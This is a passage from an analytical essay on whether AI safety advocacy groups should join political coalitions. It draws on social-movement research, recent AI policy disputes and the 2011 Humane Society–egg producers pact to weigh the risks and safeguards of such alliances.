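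Among the eight cases, Kennedy's position in Trump's cabinet was the closest to that of a junior coalition partner. Most movements, unlike junior parties, aren't on the ballot, so disappointed supporters can't vote against them. Supporters can stop donating or volunteering, but that is harder for researchers to count. The European figures are therefore better evidence of blurred identity than of how much support a movement would lose.

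### Schlozman on lasting alliances

In *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), Daniel Schlozman makes the case for movements joining a party. He compares movements that became "anchors", central parts of a party's coalition that shape its priorities over decades, with movements that didn't. Organised labour became an anchor of the Democratic Party in the 1930s, and the Christian right became one in the Republican Party after the 1970s. The abolitionists after the Civil War, the Populists and the 1960s anti-war movement did not become anchors.

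The labour movement and the Christian right had organisations that could keep supplying votes, money and networks after public attention moved on. Both also had brokers, whom the book calls "mid-level figures with deep ties spanning party and movement" (quoted in Engler and Engler's interview with its author). A broker knows what the movement's members will accept and what the party's candidates can safely promise. By contrast, the 1960s activists brought no lasting organisation into the Democratic Party, and the Populists lost theirs before they had secured a place in a larger party.

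Access to nominations may also matter. Amenta and colleagues cite research on the Christian right which found that the openness of the parties' nomination processes to the movement explained more of the difference in election results between states than the movement's support did. A large movement may therefore get little from a party whose leaders can keep it out of candidate selection.

The movements that anchored parties made large sacrifices to do so. In the late 1940s, as the Cold War began, the labour movement expelled Communist-led unions that contained its most dedicated organisers. The Christian right had to accept that it would not build a Christian America. Both gave up the freedom to criticise their allies whenever they liked. Paul Engler objected that a movement that drives out its best organisers destroys the strength that made the party want it. Schlozman didn't disagree, but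 replied that movements often have fewer good alternatives than people imagine.

The rewards were also incomplete. Labour repeatedly failed to win serious reform of labour law, and before Dobbs the Christian right had reversed little of the cultural change it opposed. Schlozman answers that a party at least does not abandon an anchor as soon as it leaves the news, and that the Christian right kept its influence after its share of the population stopped growing. Trump's treatment of abortion opponents since 2022 weakens this argument somewhat, because the party reconsidered what it would concede in return for an anchor's support.

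The same loyal group could be an anchor in Schlozman's terms or a captive in Frymer's. Which term fits depends partly on whether the party could win without the group's organisation and partly on whether the group's demands frighten other voters. Both conditions can change, so an anchor can become a captive even if its own behaviour stays the same.

Schlozman doesn't recommend his model to every movement. He says that one whose goal is "to affect some sliver of policy" should work with both parties, as the pharmaceutical industry does, and he calls such a movement a pressure group. He also admits that he might have given the gay rights movement bad advice, because it won same-sex marriage largely by changing how people thought, without becoming an anchor in either party. His main comparison covers only five movements, two that became anchors and three that did not, and he chose them knowing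 how each had ended.

### What carries over to a movement with money and few voters

Much of this evidence concerns movements unlike AI safety. Amenta and colleagues define a political movement as one that mobilises ordinary citizens to overcome a lack of political power, and they exclude business and professional groups from their review. The AI safety movement has some features of both political movements and professional groups. It opposes a far richer industry, but many of its members are professionals with good access to officials, and some of its donors work for the companies it wants to regulate.

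The findings that depend on large numbers of people apply poorly to safety groups. These groups can't move a bloc of voters between parties as the Anti-Saloon League did, and they have never held marches that could shrink after an ally wins. Schlozman's theory applies only in part. He counts money and networks among the things a movement can offer, but both of the movements he describes as anchors also had millions of ordinary supporters.

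The evidence about what an ally stands to lose should carry over better, since a politician can compare what a demand would gain and lose him whether the movement offers votes, money or advice. The finding about alternatives should also carry over better. Security officials needed outside experts less once they had built their own tests, much as Merkel needed the Free Democrats less once she could turn to the Greens.

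Money makes it easier to leave a coalition in one respect, because a donor can support a Republican in one district and a Democrat in the next without giving up a lifelong party loyalty. Abortion opponents and anti-war Democrats found that loyalty hard to give up. But a rival can match a donation much more easily than it can recruit a congregation, and Leading the Future had raised more than Public First. A few large donors can also change their minds together. Amenta and colleagues cite a study of the civil rights movement in the South that linked success in getting policies carried out to several strengths, including drawing much of its support from its own members.

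Expertise and protest are most useful at different stages of lawmaking. Amenta and colleagues divide the process into putting an issue on the agenda, writing the bill, passing it and carrying it out. Protest has its greatest effect on the agenda. The Townsend Plan, a campaign for old-age pensions that quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, could not present coherent testimony to Congress. AI safety groups have the reverse problem. They can help write a bill but need other people's votes to pass it. Researchers have studied the slower work of writing bills much less than protest, so the evidence is thinnest on the kind of influence safety groups are best placed to have.

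## How to judge an alliance before joining it

Eight cases are too few to predict how a new alliance will turn out, but they suggest what a movement should find out before joining one. It should rely on evidence that a sceptical outsider could also see, such as votes, budgets and draft bills. People tend to trust or doubt an ally's intentions depending on whether they want the alliance, and neither side can prove the other wrong.

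| Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| Can the movement leave, and does the ally believe it? | How often its members, donors or endorsements have gone to the ally's rival, and whether the rival wants them |
| Which ally loses if the movement wins? | Who would pay for the demand, and how many votes and how much money they bring to the coalition |
| Can outsiders check the demand? | Whether a roll call, a published report or the text of a law would show that the ally had met it |
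| What must the movement support in return? | What the ally has asked of its other partners in the past few years |
| Who controls the funds and the spokesmen? | The largest donor's share of the budget, and who can approve or stop a public statement |
| What follows if the ally wins or loses? | What the ally did when it last held power, and whether the movement's members stayed active |
| What event would end the alliance? | A date or a vote that both sides have written down |

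A movement should consider both how free it would be to leave and how much its demand would harm an ally. The harm to the ally seemed to matter more in the disputes over abortion and pesticides. A movement that can't leave, and whose demand would hurt a larger partner, should expect very little from the alliance.

Knowing what the ally believes is harder. One test is for the movement's leaders to ask their ten largest donors privately whether they would give to a rival-party candidate who promised the same bill. If eight say no, the ally's staff have probably already realized that most of these donors wouldn't support the other party.

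Some allies promise more than they can deliver. In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. Groups needed shared interests and a shared way of describing the problem, but their representatives also had to see a benefit in pooling resources and make believable commitments to provide what they had promised and to settle disputes. A union that offers the support of 20 legislators should be able to name an earlier bill for which it secured their support.

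Spokesmen can cause trouble quickly. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to direct its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. The center could end the relationship because it employed him, but a movement can't dismiss an ally's spokesman.

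An ally may also behave differently once it wins. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht warned safety advocates against helping right-wing populists push the technology investors out of Trump's administration. Some populist senators had proposed strong AI safety bills, but he called their commitments "incidental" and pointed out that legislators who propose bills with little chance of passing don't face the pressures of governing. He also thought the divisions among Republicans gave outsiders room to bargain that a united party would not. His advice depends on the politics of that moment, but a movement can always ask whether a potential ally supported its demand before the demand became popular.

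### A worked example

Suppose a movement working alone has a 10 per cent chance of getting a useful AI law. An alliance would raise the chance of some law to 30 per cent, but only half of such laws would keep the safety provision the movement wants. The chance of a useful law would then be 15 per cent, so joining would be better than working alone. Joining would be worse if fewer than one in three of the laws kept the provision, because a third of 30 per cent is 10 per cent.

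This leaves out the effect of losing access to the other party. Suppose there will be a second attempt after the next election, which either party is equally likely to win. A movement that stayed out has another 10 per cent chance whoever wins, so its chance of succeeding at least once is 19 per cent. A movement that joined has a 15 per cent chance if its ally wins and none if the other party does, which averages 7.5 per cent. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 15 per cent plus 7.5 per cent of the remaining 85, or about 21 per cent.

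A weak law could make things worse if Congress then believed it had dealt with the subject. If passing any law at the first attempt rules out a second attempt, the alliance's chance falls to about 20 per cent.

| What the movement takes into account | Chance alone | Chance in the alliance | Share of laws that must keep the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| Two attempts, with no access to the other party | 19% | 21% | 44% |
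| Two attempts, no access, and a weak law ends the matter | 19% | 20% | 47% |

Joining the alliance is still worthwhile in every row, but only barely in the last. If the true share of laws that kept the provision were 40 per cent instead of half, the movement should join when it has only one chance and stay out when it expects two.

The share is also the figure negotiators are most likely to overestimate, since they have just spent weeks hearing the ally's promises. The ally's record is a better guide. The movement can list the bills the ally passed with a smaller partner's help and count how many kept what the partner had asked for. Few allies will have passed enough such bills to distinguish 40 per cent from 50, so a movement with figures this close should decide on other grounds, such as what it must support in return.

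### Single-issue discipline

Some activists want the movement to have one demand and as many kinds of supporter as possible. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website for AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to a ban on superintelligence (AI smarter than humans). It advises against adding positions on AI art or robotic weapons, because the coalition would lose people who disagreed with them. It cites the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and cooperated on nuclear treaties even though each saw the other as a terrible threat.

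Under a stricter version, the movement's leaders would also keep quiet about housing, immigration and foreign wars. Each opinion they voice on these subjects drives away some listeners who might have agreed with them about AI, and gives opponents a reason to call AI safety a partisan cause.

Judging allies by a single issue resembles the strategy of the Anti-Saloon League, but the League had a bloc of voters who would change parties over one issue, and AI safety does not. The comparison with Cold War cooperation has a similar weakness. The American and Soviet governments cooperated because each could destroy the other, whereas a political party loses little by ignoring a small movement. A single test would also leave the movement no principled way to refuse an ally like the Ku Klux Klan, which supported Prohibition.

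Agreeing on an exact demand avoids much of the trouble with conflationary alliances. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they accept its proposed solution. An illustrator who fears for her income and a researcher who fears extinction can both support a pause without agreeing on the reason. They could still disagree about which models the pause covers and when it ends, so the organisers should settle both early. Organisers seeking a ban on "superintelligence" would also need to define the term early, because it has no settled legal meaning.

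Avoiding other causes may not keep AI safety out of party politics. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that the movement must avoid the polarisation that overtook climate change. Climate campaigners did take up other causes, but oil companies would have opposed them anyway, and AI companies have as much reason to oppose limits on their products.

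### Many separate groups with different allies

Leicht would rather have many safety groups, each with its own allies and donors. He expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and thinks many may spend the money on politics. If only a few groups are ready to take it, most of the money will support a single strategy, which currently relies on left-leaning allies and on refusing to trade away state laws. If that strategy failed, it would damage the whole movement.

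Different politicians also need different messengers. A Republican presidential candidate might listen to a safety donor, but not one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to talk about catastrophic risk but refuse to meet a group with ties to AI companies. Leicht adds that a few large organisations are easy to oppose, because rivals can raise money against them and follow them into the same races, as happened to Alex Bores in New York.

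The benefit of having several groups depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of five groups has a 10 per cent chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the same events, such as a scandal or an opportunity, would make all five fail or succeed together, that chance is still 10 per cent. For groups that share donors, staff and opinions, it is probably closer to 10 per cent than to 41.

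Even if two groups are legally separate, the public may still judge each by what the other does. PauseAI and PauseAI US, for example, have different leaders and approaches. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public will credit or blame each for the other's actions, whatever disclaimers they publish, unless one of them changes its name.

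Separate groups can also undercut one another. If one demands outside audits and another will accept a company's own assessment, a senator looking for an easy way to get credit can choose self-assessment and quote the group that accepted it. Leicht accepts the risk of "safety-versus-safety fights in Congress" because nobody yet knows which policies are best, and competition might help identify them. Donors would have to give up some control, because the experienced political operatives he wants to recruit won't take orders on tactics.

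Leicht also gives the case for the opposite strategy. On this view, Democrats will lead any effort to regulate technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions and child-safety groups, so a safety donor should join that coalition or spend the money on something else. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks it overrates what more political spending can achieve. Both sides can cite the November elections, because Democrats won Congress but will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

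### Narrow groups instead of a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued against trying to create a popular movement at all, because the useful policies keep changing with the technology, while a movement's members tend to treat a new demand as a betrayal of the old one. He says a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have an unworkable demand today.

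Members also can't see whether they are succeeding, because they can't observe the risk of extinction falling. Road-safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still know they were pursuing the same goal. Leicht expects a safety movement to drift towards related causes with clearer results, such as jobs, the environment or opposition to big companies.

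He also fears that organised support would make existing support look fake. Politicians don't much care about 5,000 protesters' votes, but they may take the protest as a sign of a wider mood. If they learn that safety donors recruited the protesters, the protest becomes weaker evidence of that mood. He thinks the ten-year ban on state AI laws failed partly because the opposition was plainly genuine.

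Leicht instead proposes groups that each speak for one set of people on one subject. His model is Encode, a youth group that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could represent workers or artists. He thinks other causes would find these groups harder to take over, and that a mistake by one would do less damage to established safety organisations.

Some of this is persuasive, but professional groups can drift as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation isn't a mass movement, yet it campaigned against the Trahan–Obernolte draft with advertisements about chatbot deaths. Leicht also thinks the narrow groups would benefit because the public wouldn't identify them as mainly concerned with AI safety. But if safety donors fund them, opponents could accuse them of manufacturing support at least as easily as they could accuse a protest movement. The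 groups would need to disclose their funding, which would weaken the separation he wants.

Leicht's comparison with the British campaign to leave the European Union can also support the other side. He uses it to show that people who unite around one policy for different reasons can't easily move on to another. But that campaign won, and a movement that needs only one law might not mind breaking up afterwards. Leicht answers that AI safety has no single demand of that size, though supporters of a pause or a ban would say it does.

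### A broad popular coalition

Supporters of a broad coalition argue that the movement is weak on its own. Alex McCoy of Humans First, the group accused of hiding its organisers' employer, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". A March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew a couple of hundred people at most. McCoy expects Congress to pass some kind of AI law and thinks the organised groups that turn up will decide what is in it.

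Sherman, who now runs the AI Risk Network, wants safety advocates to approach people worried about their children, their jobs or a local data centre, and to treat these concerns as "side roads" to the subject of extinction risk. McCoy says the concerns share a cause, which is a few companies that answer to nobody. On this view, the movement loses little by talking about jobs, because the public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI.

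The strategy would be quite uncomfortable for safety advocates, who would have to campaign beside people whose beliefs about AI they consider wrong and let others choose much of the message. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm such an alliance. He gave the example of the dispute over how much water data centres use.

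Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, review research that gives the broad strategy some support. In a comparison of five Latin American countries, campaigns against free-market reforms did better where activists formed broad coalitions, and a study of campaigns against hospital privatisation in the United States had similar results. But both studies cover efforts to stop a policy, and the alliance against the ten-year ban also found that easier than agreeing to a trade.

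Broad coalitions don't always need shared beliefs. In the late nineteenth century, the Farmers' Alliance, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the National Consumers' League all campaigned against adulterated food. The farmers blamed big business in the East, the temperance women thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the consumers' league wanted to protect the household. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that loose alliances need less agreement than intensive ones. By contrast, women's suffrage groups found common ground with the temperance union only after the suffragists began to emphasise the differences between the sexes. This change won them a large ally and may have been worthwhile, but it also meant that the alliance had steered how they argued for the vote.

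Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks the climate movement's many factions could work together because they shared one goal, to slow and reverse warming. She isn't sure AI's critics could agree on one, and suggests they meet regularly to look for it. Until they agree, a safety group can test each ally separately. Before its staff spend a month helping a union fight layoffs, the group can ask the union to add outside audits of AI models to its own demands. A union that refuses is unlikely to defend the audits when a committee wants to remove them.

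### When time is short

Staying out of an alliance is risky too, though critics of alliances often write as if it were safe. In the worked example, a movement that stays out has a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing at its first attempt. If the danger is urgent, the movement can't wait for allies who agree with it about everything.

If Anyone Builds It argues that people who agree on everything can't prevent a catastrophe by themselves, because too many countries have to coordinate and too many factions are divided. Successful movements have also taken a long time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, draws hope from the British campaign against slavery, but Transformer points out that the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787, the slave trade was banned twenty years later, and slavery itself ended about thirty years after that. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI within a few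 years can't plan on a campaign that long.

A movement that expects only one chance has little reason to protect its future access to the other party, so joining the alliance is worthwhile if just over a third of the laws would keep the safety provision. If the movement expects several chances, that share should be closer to half.

Urgency weakens a movement's bargaining position, because an ally who knows the movement is in a hurry can offer it less. And if time is short, nobody may get the chance to repair a weak law. Urgency is therefore a better reason to accept a disagreeable ally than to accept a vaguely worded bill.

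### Safeguards and the egg producers' pact

A movement that decides to join an alliance can still limit its risk by putting the terms in writing, confining the alliance to one bill, keeping its funding separate and announcing in advance what would make it leave. A pact between the Humane Society of the United States, the country's largest animal protection group, and its old opponents in the egg industry shows how several of these safeguards work.

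The Humane Society had campaigned for years to end the caging of laying hens. In July 2011 it signed an agreement with United Egg Producers, whose members kept at least 90 per cent of American laying hens. Greene and Cowan (2014) describe the terms in *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare*, a report for Congress. Both sides would ask Congress to make producers replace conventional cages, over 15 years or more, with larger ones that had perches and nesting boxes. The Humane Society stopped insisting on cage-free farming, suspended ballot campaigns in Oregon and Washington, and promised not to start or fund other state campaigns, or lawsuits and investigations against the producers.

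The egg producers wanted one national standard, and the Humane Society wanted a federal law on farm animals. The federal law would have overridden state laws in Arizona, California, Michigan and Ohio, according to Agri Marketing, so the bargain resembled the later ones over AI preemption.

The Humane Society's written promises, as Greene and Cowan list them, left it free to pressure companies that buy eggs. In April 2012 it celebrated Burger King's decision to switch to cage-free eggs by 2017, a higher standard than the one in its own bill.

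The Humane Society also made its exit condition public. Its spokesman Paul Shapiro told a journalist that if the bill failed, "then the agreement would be off" and ballot measures and lawsuits would probably return (article reposted by SAOVA News, 2011). The producers had reason to believe him, because the Humane Society had persuaded California's voters to ban the cages in 2008. Abortion opponents had no similar record to back up their threats to withhold canvassers.

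A target date doesn't protect a movement unless the agreement ends when the date passes. WATTAgNet's *Egg producers, Humane Society reach agreement on layer housing standards* reports that the producers and the Humane Society aimed to have a law on hen housing in place by June 30, 2012. Congress had not voted by then, but the pact continued until February 2014, when the producers stopped seeking the bill and the two sides agreed not to extend their memorandum, according to AASV's *UEP backs off effort to pass Egg Bill* (2014).

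The bill failed mainly because the egg producers couldn't win the support of the rest of agriculture. It had 153 co-sponsors in the House in its first Congress, but other livestock groups feared that it would lead to rules for their own animals. Even the egg industry was divided. United Egg Producers' executive committee approved the pact in votes that were not unanimous, and never put it to the general membership.

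Some animal advocates thought the Humane Society had conceded too much. The Humane Farming Association's *Industry Drops Egg Bill* (2014) claimed that the producers had never expected the bill to pass and had wanted only to get the Humane Society on record as accepting the larger cages. If so, the industry won a lasting concession by making a promise it only had to keep temporarily.

The damage seems to have been limited, though. Animal Charity Evaluators' *FAP 2015 year in review* (2016) reports that the Humane Society was soon preparing a referendum in Massachusetts. It also includes press comments that mention Costco's move away from cages and a forecast that California's egg market would become almost entirely cage-free within five years. The comments are a flattering selection, but they show that endorsing larger cages did not stop the Humane Society from campaigning against cages altogether.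 Its clearest loss was the more than two years in which it had promised not to pursue state ballot measures.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Steering, and requests that grow over time | The ally signs but can't deliver |
| An alliance for one bill | Expendable use in the ally's other fights | The alliance ends before officials carry out the law |
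| Separate funding | Capture by an ally who pays the staff | Outsiders still treat the groups as one |
| Public exit conditions | Capture through a threat nobody believes | The deadline slips, or leaving would hurt the movement more than the ally |

Separate funding matters most when the ally is much richer than the movement, because a group that would have to lay off half its staff if the ally withdrew its money is unlikely to oppose that ally. Written limits and one-bill alliances suit a group that has expertise but few voters, because both depend on knowing exactly what a law should say. For example, a safety group and a union could publish the clauses that each requires in an AI bill and agree that either may withdraw its support if a committee removes one of them. While drafting the list, they might find that they can't agree on a bill at all, which is better to learn then than after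 a year of campaigning together.
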